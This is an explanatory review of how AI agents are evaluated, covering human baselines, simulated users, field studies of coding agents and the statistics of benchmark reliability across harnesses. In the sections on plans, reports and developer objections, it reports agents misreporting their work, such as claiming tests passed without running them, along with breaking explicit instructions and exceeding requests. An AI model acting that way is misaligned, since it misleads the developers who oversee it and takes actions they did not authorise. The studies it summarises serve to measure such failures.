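A human baseline, the score that people get on a benchmark, depends on supplied conditions just as a model's score does. The SymptomAI study shows how assigning roles can affect the comparison. The agent conducted the interviews, and clinicians read the transcripts and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Other clinicians, who didn't know who had written which list, judged the agent's lists more accurate, with odds of being right about 2.6 times as high.

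The clinicians could not ask the patient anything, so they had to rely on answers to the agent's questions and whatever the user had volunteered. Taking a patient's history is a large part of diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 of 80 patients.

The agent's advantage was clearest when clinicians had little confidence in their own list of diagnoses, and the two did about equally well when clinicians were confident. A doctor would presumably have asked another question in the doubtful cases. But the agent also did better on conversations that clinicians rated as complete enough for an accurate diagnosis, so missing questions may not explain the whole difference. The result supports the claim that the agent diagnoses better from a transcript, but each would have to interview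 patients to show which does better in a consultation.

The Open Library task raises the same problem. A volunteer who knows the project, can ask its maintainers questions and has a week would have large advantages over a model with 50 turns. A stranger limited to 50 commands and no questions would have the same restrictions as the model, but hardly anyone programs that way. Matching the conditions is right for comparing abilities. For a company deciding whom to give the work to, it makes more sense to give each side its usual tools, time and help, and to report the differences.

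### Fixed roles and realistic ones

Fixed, simulated roles make a test cheap and easy to repeat. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, Barres and colleagues could run all 279 tasks in their benchmark once for about $40. Another team can use the same simulated customer with the same instructions to compare a new agent with old ones, without recruiting anyone. Real customers differ from one another and learn as they go, which makes small differences between agents hard to detect.

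A simulated customer also becomes more reliable when the designers restrict what it can do. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user made errors in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones, but in only 16% of telecom ones, where the state of the phone limited what the customer could do and report. In 6% of the telecom conversations, the error made the task impossible. These are errors in following the script, but even a simulated customer that follows it perfectly may be more patient and better organised than a real one.

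For claims about real users, Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers use simulated users to compare many agents, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and report whether the ranking of agents stays the same. The tests with people would need several agents and enough conversations with each to distinguish a real change in rank from chance.

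## Observations of AI systems in real work

Researchers who brought in real people as customers still chose the tasks and assigned everyone a role. Other researchers have studied developers who use coding agents on their own projects. These developers decide what to ask for, how much to explain, when to step in and what to keep, all of which a benchmark fixes in advance.

### What developers supply along the way

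In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected coding sessions from public software projects whose developers had installed a logging tool from Entire.io. The tool saves each session's transcript and records which lines of the finished code came from the agent. The September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

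The most common specific purpose of developers' requests was understanding existing code (18.2%), ahead of creating new code (12.1%). *RealSWE* (2026) analysed 718 requests from the same source, keeping only the first from each session, and found that most are casual, confident commands. The Open Library task, in contrast, comes with a detailed specification.

Developers in the SWE-chat sessions supplied much of the missing detail later. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back in about half. The second figure is not a failure rate, because a language model sorted the messages and the "pushback" category includes replies that only add information.

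About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes, up from 44% in the April release. Better models may explain some of the rise, but the mix of users and agents also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled between the releases, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

The worst sessions may be missing because the tool does not publish the log if a developer abandons everything the agent wrote. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 51 if 30% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero. In addition, about 16% of the recorded sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

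### Plans, actions and reports

Coding agents often write down a plan, act, and then summarize what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses these plans and summaries to test Suchman's claim that plans are a resource for action and do not control it. The experiments that altered SWE-agent's prompt had varied a plan that the harness supplied, but this study examined plans that the agents wrote themselves, in the 5,851 sessions of the April release of SWE-chat.

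Each session can leave three records. The stated plan describes what the agent intends to do, in prose or a task list written by the agent. The action log is the harness's automatic record of the agent's commands, file edits and other tool calls. The final report is the agent's last message to the developer.

To compare the three, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each into a sequence of action types: reading, writing, executing, fetching from the network, organising tasks and helper agents, and other. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the planned steps in the agent's prose and the claims in its report. Divergence is one minus the share of the plan that appears, in order, in the log:

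$$D=1-\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of planned steps, and $\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)$ is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log, with gaps allowed.

Suppose an agent working on the Open Library task plans to read the ISBNdb code, write the Google Books function, run the tests and update the documentation. It actually reads two files, runs the existing tests, writes the function and reads one more file. In its report, the agent mentions writing the function, running the tests and updating the documentation.

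| Record | Sequence of action types |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute, write |
| Log | read, read, execute, write, read |
| Report | write, execute, write |

The longest sequence that the plan and the log share is read, execute, write. That is three of the four planned steps, so $D=1-3/4=0.25$. The measure is coarse because it compares only the types of steps. The agent never updated the documentation, but the formula matches that planned update with the writing of the function.

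Among the 2,646 sessions with both a recognisable plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. The second figure is rough. A step counts as dropped only if the log contains no action of its type, so the agent in the example counts as having dropped nothing, which suggests that the true rate is higher. But when the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, they found that the agent's text did not state 33 of them, so some of the steps counted as dropped may never have been planned.

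Developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). The interval rules out a large effect but not a modest one. These edits are also an imperfect measure of the agent's mistakes, because developers change code for other reasons.

This result, like those of the experiments with altered plans, is compatible with both Suchman's view and Vera and Simon's. For evaluators, it means that following a plan closely is a poor substitute for a good outcome.

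### How reports drift towards the plan

Suchman also argued that people's accounts of their actions make them look more planned than they were. To look for this in the agents' reports, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich subtracted the share of the report that fits the log from the share that fits the plan:

$$\text{drift}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)-\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

In the example, all three steps of the report appear in order in the plan, but only two appear in order in the log, so the drift is $(3-2)/3$, or about 0.33. A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

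Reports were not generally skewed towards the plan. The median drift was zero, and drift was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. But drift tended to be higher when the agent's actions departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

Part of that correlation follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. Any sequence that the report shares with the plan is then in the log too, so drift cannot be positive. More generally, drift cannot exceed $D\times|P|/|R|$, a ceiling that rises with divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich showed that the lengths of the three records do not explain the correlation, but this doesn't remove the ceiling. A comparison with reports swapped between sessions would help show how much of the drift comes from the way agents write their reports.

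The reports mentioned only 9.4% of the agents' actions on average, mostly because they were short. A typical report made four claims about 59 actions, and each claim could match only one action. The study could not reliably measure whether the claims were true, which matters more. A language model judged whether the log supported the claims that text matching could not settle. When the researchers judged 99 of these claims by hand, they found support for 36%, while the model had found support for 67%. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from their overall figure of 35% unsupported claims, though the true share seems to be higher, since the model accepted more claims than they did.

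One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contains no command to do so.

In the Open Library task, such a false report would not lower the model's score, because the grader runs the hidden tests and does not check the final message. In ordinary use, a developer may rely on that message to decide what to check. The benchmark therefore does not measure an important ability, telling the person in charge what the agent has and has not done.

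The study covers only coding, and 83% of its sessions used Claude Code. Fewer than half the sessions had a usable plan, and agents may behave differently on tasks where they don't write one. The sessions date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer models may report their work more accurately.

### What developers object to

Inaccurate reports are also common in a larger collection of sessions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 extracted candidate episodes and rejected nearly half in a second check, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

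An episode can belong to more than one category, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Share of episodes (%) | All | In a code editor | At the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
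| Went beyond the request | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Ran malformed commands | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Hidden tests are designed to catch faulty code, so they would usually miss an agent that ignores a request to wait for approval or turns a small database change into a full migration, as long as the code works. The table may understate the problem of faulty code, because developers often fix small errors themselves without telling the agent.

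Broken instructions made up a larger share of episodes with command-line agents than with agents in code editors. But the two settings involved different agents and different work, so the interface may not be the cause. Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back. Their method makes a high figure likely, because it counts an episode only if the developer objected, which leaves out mistakes the agent noticed first.

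Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but broken instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. This may be because tests of code reward improvements in coding more than improvements in following instructions or reporting accurately. The study does not establish that cause, and its users and agents also changed over the period. Because 5,785 of its sessions come from SWE-chat, the study also does not independently confirm the plan study's results.

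### Review standards and unwritten rules

Benchmarks also define what counts as finished work. SWE-bench relies on hidden tests, but a maintainer of an open-source project also considers whether the code is readable, follows the project's style and fits with the rest of the software.

In METR's blind review, maintainers would have rejected about half the AI-written patches that passed the tests, and scores based on their decisions were 24 points lower than scores based on the tests. Both figures are relative to how human-written patches did. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The gap was about the same, so a lack of final polish does not explain it.

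Review standards can also separate models with similar test scores. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Maintainers with strict standards might therefore rank the three differently from the tests, although METR used only one harness and four maintainers.

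The review still left out parts of a maintainer's normal work. The maintainers judged old issues without the project's automated checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

Many of a project's standards are not written down. An experienced contributor may know why the maintainers rejected a similar change years ago, or which part of the code they plan to replace. A new contributor can ask, or learn from the comments on a first attempt. A model in a SWE-bench run can do neither, so it may break an unwritten convention.

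### Developers with and without AI

METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

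In a study by Becker and colleagues, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and they reported that the AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about their projects. Both findings may help explain the slowdown, but the evidence is tentative because the study examined 21 possible factors in a small sample.

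The slowdown is now a historical result from early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase). For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4% (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

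METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial missed tasks where they expected AI to help most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

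Since then, METR has relied more heavily on less controlled evidence. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. The first trial gives reason to doubt such estimates, because developers in it believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

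METR (2026) used transcripts rather than self-reports to estimate productivity gains. A language model reviewed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff members and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before, but some colleagues at METR disagree. The later evidence suggests that AI now speeds up many developers, but it does not establish by how much.

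### Why field records rarely rank models

Researchers cannot easily use any of these records of real work to determine which model is best. Tang and colleagues did not compare models, because one of their two sources does not record which model the developer used, and in the other, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labelled responses. A larger sample does not necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but every session used Claude Code.

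Even with many models in the data, developers would still choose a model for each job. The better model could then score lower because developers give it harder requests, as in Li's invented example. Randomly assigning models to requests would remove this bias, but developers would have to accept a model they had not chosen, and METR's second trial shows how unwilling people can be to give up their usual tools.

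Some benchmark designers instead reuse real sessions. Baumann and colleagues describe SWE-Together, which turns SWE-chat sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, and note that the simulated user in SWE-INTERACT also draws on these sessions. Every model can then start from the same real request. But the developer's recorded replies responded to another agent's work, so when a new agent does something different, the simulator has to generate replies the developer never gave.

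## Statistical analyses of which conclusions survive a change of conditions

Evaluators can seldom rank models from records of real work, so those who want a ranking go back to benchmarks. Each benchmark result comes from particular tasks in a particular harness, and evaluators have to estimate whether the ranking would hold if either changed. Schools and exam boards have the same problem, because a pupil's mark on an essay depends on the topic and the examiner. In the 1960s the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory to estimate how far such marks would hold if the topic and the examiner changed.

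### Signal and noise in a ranking

The analyst first decides what to rank, for example pupils, and then which conditions the ranking should hold across. An examiner's tastes are a source of error if pupils could get any examiner, but part of what pupils have to satisfy if they will only ever write for that one. The analyst then collects marks from several topics and examiners and splits their variation among pupils, topics, examiners and the combinations of these.

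A strict examiner who takes five marks off every essay doesn't change the order of the pupils, provided they all have the same examiner. An examiner who likes long sentences can change the order, because this helps some pupils more than others. For a ranking, only uneven effects like this count as noise. Ranking reliability is

$$R=\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{signal}+\text{noise}}$$

where the signal is the variance between pupils that would remain after averaging over every topic and examiner of interest.

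In a benchmark, the models correspond to the pupils, the tasks to the topics, and the harnesses to the examiners. The table lists the parts of the variation, with examples of what might cause each.

| Part of the variation | Example | Effect on a ranking of models that share tasks and harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model programs better everywhere | Signal |
| Task | The Google Books task is hard for every model | None |
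| Harness | One harness wastes steps, whichever model it runs | None |
| Task and harness | One harness cannot start a certain project's tests | None |
| Model and task | One model happens to know Open Library's code well | Noise |
| Model and harness | One model calls tools that the harness lacks | Noise |
| Residual | Luck, and anything specific to one run | Noise |

Wang and colleagues built a harness whose features they could switch off one at a time, and showed clearly that a feature's effect can depend on the model. Removing the planning tool cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on hospital browser tasks from 18% to about zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded on 44% of the same tasks with the tool and did no worse without it.

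For someone choosing a finished product, this interaction is signal rather than noise, because they want a model and a harness that work well together. *AI Cartography* (2026), which applies the theory to collections of benchmarks, states the general rule that what counts as true variation and what counts as error depends on the decision being made.

### The formula for ranking models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agent benchmarks. Each result in their data is a pass or a fail, so they estimated effects on the log-odds of passing, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a pass. On this scale, adding 1 takes a 50% chance to 73%. Their formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models is

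$$R_{\text{model}}=\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MH}}{n_H}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_T\,n_H}}$$

Here $n_T$ is the number of tasks and $n_H$ the number of harnesses, and every model attempts every task in every harness. $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. $\sigma^2_{MT}$ comes from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, and its contribution shrinks as the benchmark adds tasks. $\sigma^2_{MH}$ comes from models suiting particular harnesses, and only adding harnesses reduces its contribution. The contribution of the residual $\sigma^2_e$ shrinks with the total number of runs. On the log-odds scale, $\sigma^2_e$ is always $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29, which is the variance of the standard logistic distribution.

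Suppose the variance is 1 for model, 1 for model by task and 0.5 for model by harness. With 50 tasks and one harness,

$$R_{\text{model}}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{0.5}{1}+\frac{3.29}{50}}=\frac{1}{1.586}\approx 0.63$$

Almost all the noise is the 0.5 from the harness, which more tasks cannot reduce.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Ranking reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
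| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |

With one harness, the ceiling is $1/(1+0.5)$, or 0.67. Splitting the same 50 runs between two harnesses does better than running 500 tasks in one, although the formula doesn't include the work of setting up a second harness.

Reliability is easier to understand as the chance of ranking two models correctly. If abilities and errors are both normally distributed, a reliability of 0.63 means that two randomly chosen models are ranked correctly about 79% of the time, and 0.86 means about 88%, compared with 50% by chance.

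### Systems and models on nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues used 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project of researchers at Princeton University. The data cover 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks, whose tasks range from programming contests to airline customer service. One network run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.

The table gives their median estimates. The second column shows how many pairings of a model and a harness the leaderboard tested, out of all those possible on that benchmark.

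| Benchmark | Pairings tested | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 56 of 102 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 37 of 51 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 25 of 38 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 42 of 69 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 26 of 48 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
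| USACO | 14 of 26 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 34 of 42 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 30 of 36 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 23 of 26 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

According to the bell-curve calculation, these benchmarks put two randomly chosen systems in the right order 92% to 98% of the time, and two randomly chosen models 63% to 87% of the time.

The difference follows partly from the definitions. When the aim is to rank systems, differences between harnesses and between pairings become signal:

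$$R_{\text{system}}=\frac{\sigma^2_M+\sigma^2_H+\sigma^2_{MH}}{\sigma^2_M+\sigma^2_H+\sigma^2_{MH}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}+\sigma^2_{TH}+\sigma^2_e}{n_T}}$$

If the worked example also has a variance of 1 for harness and 1 for task by harness, a 50-task benchmark has a reliability of 0.96 for systems but 0.63 for models tested with one harness. High reliability for systems is therefore no evidence that the models are in the right order. It is also weak evidence that close competitors are in the right order, because a leaderboard with a wide range of systems includes many easy comparisons.

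Adding tasks would help very little. With unlimited tasks, the largest rise in reliability for models would be 0.097, on the airline tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

Adding harnesses should help much more. If the figures for models describe a ranking from a single harness, they closely match the variance shares that Hardy and colleagues publish. On that assumption, the formula implies that using four harnesses instead of one would raise the ceiling from 0.325 to about 0.66 on GAIA and from 0.153 to about 0.42 on Online-Mind2Web.

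### How well two harnesses agree

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the results from two randomly chosen harnesses would agree if both ran the same models on the same tasks. A value of 1 would mean that the gaps between the models were the same in both harnesses. The estimates range from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the published code. Changing the harness could therefore reorder the models almost completely on Online-Mind2Web, but would probably leave them in roughly the same order on CORE-Bench Hard.

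A harness can also change which tasks get solved without raising the total. Analysing all nine benchmarks together, Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether models or harnesses differ more in overall performance. But after allowing for how good each model and harness is in general, they put the probability at 84% that success on individual tasks depends more on the harness than on the model. If one harness handles spreadsheets well and another handles web pages well, they could solve different tasks and still get the same average.

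### When the ranking holds but the scores do not

A developer who asks whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the score itself to be stable. An effect that shifts every model equally is harmless to a ranking, but it can push a model over a fixed threshold or keep it below. The formula for absolute reliability therefore counts task difficulty, the harness's general effect and the combination of task and harness as noise too. If the variance for task difficulty in the worked example is 5, then 50 tasks in one harness give

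$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{5+1}{50}+(1+0.5)+\frac{1+3.29}{50}}\approx 0.37$$

compared with 0.63 for the ranking.

On the real leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found that absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks, and near zero on several. They do not recommend using the leaderboard's scores as absolute measurements. They estimated reliability from raw pass rates rather than log-odds, using a method that works less well for very low scores, and they call the estimates illustrative.

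### Pooling benchmarks

Finding out which model is the best agent in general also requires generalising across benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a single benchmark ranks models for this purpose with a reliability of about 0.44. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises their estimate to 0.75.

In their published estimates, the variance is about 0.61 for the model, 0.27 for how well models suit particular benchmarks, and 0.30 for how well models suit a particular harness on a particular benchmark. The gain comes from averaging over nine benchmarks, which divides the last two variances by nine and reduces their sum from 0.57 to 0.06. Another 0.13 comes from how well models suit a harness across all benchmarks, and adding benchmarks does not reduce it. Much of the interaction between models and harnesses therefore seems to be specific to particular benchmarks,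 so a harness that suits a model on web tasks need not suit it on programming tasks.

Pooling also makes evaluation cheaper. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would rank the models with a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. In a separate check, they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, and the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks. Small samples therefore give a ranking similar to the full one, though the full ranking may itself be wrong.

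Hardy and colleagues checked the rankings against four other benchmarks. Their estimates of model ability, adjusted for task and harness, put about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as the outside benchmark, averaged over the four and ignoring ties. The figure for the simple average of the leaderboard's scores was about 73%. The adjustment probably helps because models on the leaderboard did not all run in the same harnesses, so a raw average favors models that ran in better ones. But the comparisons involve only 6 to 20 models each, and the improvement was not clearly larger than chance on any single benchmark.

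The nine benchmarks also contribute unequally to reliability. It fell most when Hardy and colleagues left out CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models unusually well, so adding a different nine might not give the same gain.

### How thin the data are

Each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, usually a general-purpose one and one or two built for that benchmark. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark each. One general-purpose harness runs on eight of the nine benchmarks and provides most of the links between them.

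About a third of the possible pairings are missing, and some benchmarks have almost no data for comparing harnesses. The counts in the table imply that only two of the 24 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini ran in both harnesses, and only one of the 13 on USACO, a set of programming contest problems. Checking whether two harnesses rank models in the same order requires more than one model, so the reliability of 0.375 for USACO depends heavily on the assumptions Hardy and colleagues made before seeing the data.

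People chose which models to run in which harnesses, so the missing pairings are not random, and better-known or cheaper models may have been run in more harnesses. Hardy and colleagues do not claim to predict what would happen if an evaluator replaced one harness with another.

One of the harnesses for the airline tasks may also have given models some of the answers. In their study of τ-bench, Zhang and colleagues cite another group's finding that the benchmark's own few-shot harness, which shows the model worked examples, uses examples that overlap with the airline test. The leaderboard's airline data appear to include the same harness. If so, part of the measured harness effect on those tasks comes from leaked answers.

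With so few harnesses, the results depend heavily on the statistical method. Hardy and colleagues estimated the variance shares in five ways. The harness's share ranged from 7% to 65% for the same runs on SWE-bench Verified Mini, but only from 1% to 4% for the nine benchmarks together. This is a good reason to trust the pooled analysis more than the figures for individual benchmarks.

### Why studies report such different shares

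Published estimates of how much the harness affects benchmark scores range from almost no effect to a larger effect than the model's. Some of this disagreement disappears once the studies use the same measure.

One cause is whether a study divides up the variation in single attempts or in average scores. Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variation in single attempts to the harness and 2.7% to the model. As shares of the variation between the nine average scores in their grid, these figures rise to about 9% and 80%. Averaging removes the differences in task difficulty and most of the luck, so the harness and model account for more of the variation that remains.

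How much each factor contributes to the variation in scores also depends on the task. In Wang and colleagues' grid, which used the same models and harnesses throughout, the harness accounted for 5% of the variation in average scores on medical calculations and 25% on finding facts in long patient histories. Differences between reruns accounted for 8% of the variation on the browser tasks, but 40% on the clinical data-processing tasks. Almost every attempt at the data-processing tasks failed, so a few lucky successes could noticeably change an average.

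Grading can change which models look sensitive to the harness. When Yao and colleagues counted mostly complete work as a pass, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.73). When they required every part of a task to be complete, stronger models were no steadier than weaker ones (a correlation of +0.16).

Studies also sample very different harnesses. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard, where teams submit harnesses of their own design. Scores typically spanned 15.6 points for one model in different harnesses, 12.0 points for different models in one harness, and 5.4 points for repeat submissions of the same named system. In one case, three submissions pairing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same named harness solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, presumably because the team kept changing the harness.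 The paper warns that these observed differences cannot be attributed to the harness alone, since teams also differ in effort and may tune a harness to one model.

Standard harnesses differ less. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared systems across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Having more models than harnesses inflates this ratio slightly, because the best and worst of a larger group tend to be further apart. The version of the data that Hardy and colleagues used has nine models and four harnesses, which would account for a factor of about 1.4, so models still differed much more.

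*AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, found that the harness could matter about as much as the model. One of its three harnesses had a custom prompt written for this kind of task, and it most helped models that were weaker at solving a problem in one pass. This gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that the harness often outweighs the model on long tasks, but adding a prompt tailored to the benchmark is a larger change than switching between two ordinary products.

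The last cause, already visible in the grids, is how far apart the models are. If the variance between models in the worked example falls from 1 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, reliability with 50 tasks and one harness drops from 0.63 to 0.30. The drop occurs because the models are harder to tell apart, even though the benchmark and harness are no worse.

### Agreement between harnesses in the controlled grids

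None of these shares directly shows whether a ranking would survive a change of harness. The grids from earlier experiments can show this, because every model ran in every harness. The table reports a standard measure, the intraclass correlation, calculated from their published scores or variance shares. It removes each harness's average and estimates how much of the remaining variation comes from consistent differences between models. A value of 1 means the gaps between models are the same in every harness, and 0 means no consistent differences are detectable.

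| Grid | Models and harnesses | Agreement between harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench*, eleven models | 11 × 5 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, four kinds of task | 5 × 5 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 0.81 |
| *SciWorkBench* | 4 × 2 | 0 |
| *ShellBench*, three leading models | 3 × 5 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2026 | 3 × 3 | 0 |

The three zeros were slightly negative before rounding, and all the estimates based on three or four models are rough. The range is still similar to the one Hardy and colleagues found on the leaderboard, although they used log-odds.

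Each of the five *ShellBench* harnesses ranks the eleven models well overall but does not reliably rank the top three. The models in the May grid were also nearly tied, so its zero is not surprising. *SciWorkBench* is a more serious warning, because its two harnesses rank the models differently even though the models' averages differ by up to 14 points.

The claim that the model matters most is therefore largely compatible with the claim that rankings depend on the harness, since the first holds when comparing models that differ widely in performance and the second applies mostly to models that perform similarly.

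### What remains in dispute

No statistical analysis determines which harnesses a ranking should hold across. The theory treats the tested harnesses as a sample from a larger population, but nobody has a list of that population. If it consists of finished products, the coding experiments suggest that rankings will usually agree across harnesses when the models differ clearly in ability. If it also includes harnesses built for one benchmark, or minimal ones with no error handling, agreement will probably be lower. Two analysts could therefore correctly report different reliabilities for the same benchmark because they assumed different populations.

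The evidence also conflicts on whether the model or the harness has more effect on which individual tasks get solved. Hardy and colleagues think the harness probably has the larger effect. Liu and Han found the opposite with coding agents. Switching the model changed twice as many outcomes as switching the harness, and switching the harness changed no more than a rerun did.

The choice of harnesses is a more plausible explanation for the difference than luck. Liu and Han compared three general coding harnesses that work in much the same way, while the leaderboard mostly compares a general-purpose harness with a specialised one. Luck is an unlikely explanation because Hardy and colleagues estimated an effect that several models share, such as when nearly all of them fail a task in one harness and pass it in another, and chance variation between runs would mostly cancel out across models. An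 experiment that ran both sorts of harness on the same tasks, with reruns, could test whether the choice of harnesses explains the difference.

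## What evaluators disclose and how to test sensitivity

Readers need to know which harness produced a published ranking before they can judge whether it would hold in another. Many reports omit the harness, along with the prompts, the limits and the number of runs.

### What published results leave out

Guo and colleagues collected public results on SWE-bench Verified for their June 2026 survey of harness design. The table compares each developer's own score for a model with the best score the survey lists for that model in an open-source harness.

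| Tasks resolved (%) | Best in an open-source harness | Developer's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 family | 72.8 | 80.0 |

Guo and colleagues put the developers' advantage at 2 to 4 points for Claude and Gemini models and attribute it to harness decisions, such as the prompt and how the system chooses among candidate solutions. The figures don't establish that cause, because the two older Claude models show almost no gap and the settings behind the scores differ. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking and 74.4% at medium reasoning effort, so reasoning effort alone could produce a gap of this size. The GPT-5 row may also compare different versions of the model. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes, because the developers'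 harnesses are closed-source.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has stricter rules. Teams that submit results must attempt every task five times and may not change the time, memory or processor limits. Guo and colleagues found 75 public submissions with logs, covering 32,604 attempts. Nearly all the logs record how long an attempt took, but only 45.0% record token use and 15.2% record the cost in dollars. Even with loose matching, they could connect logs to only 55 of the 142 entries on the leaderboard.

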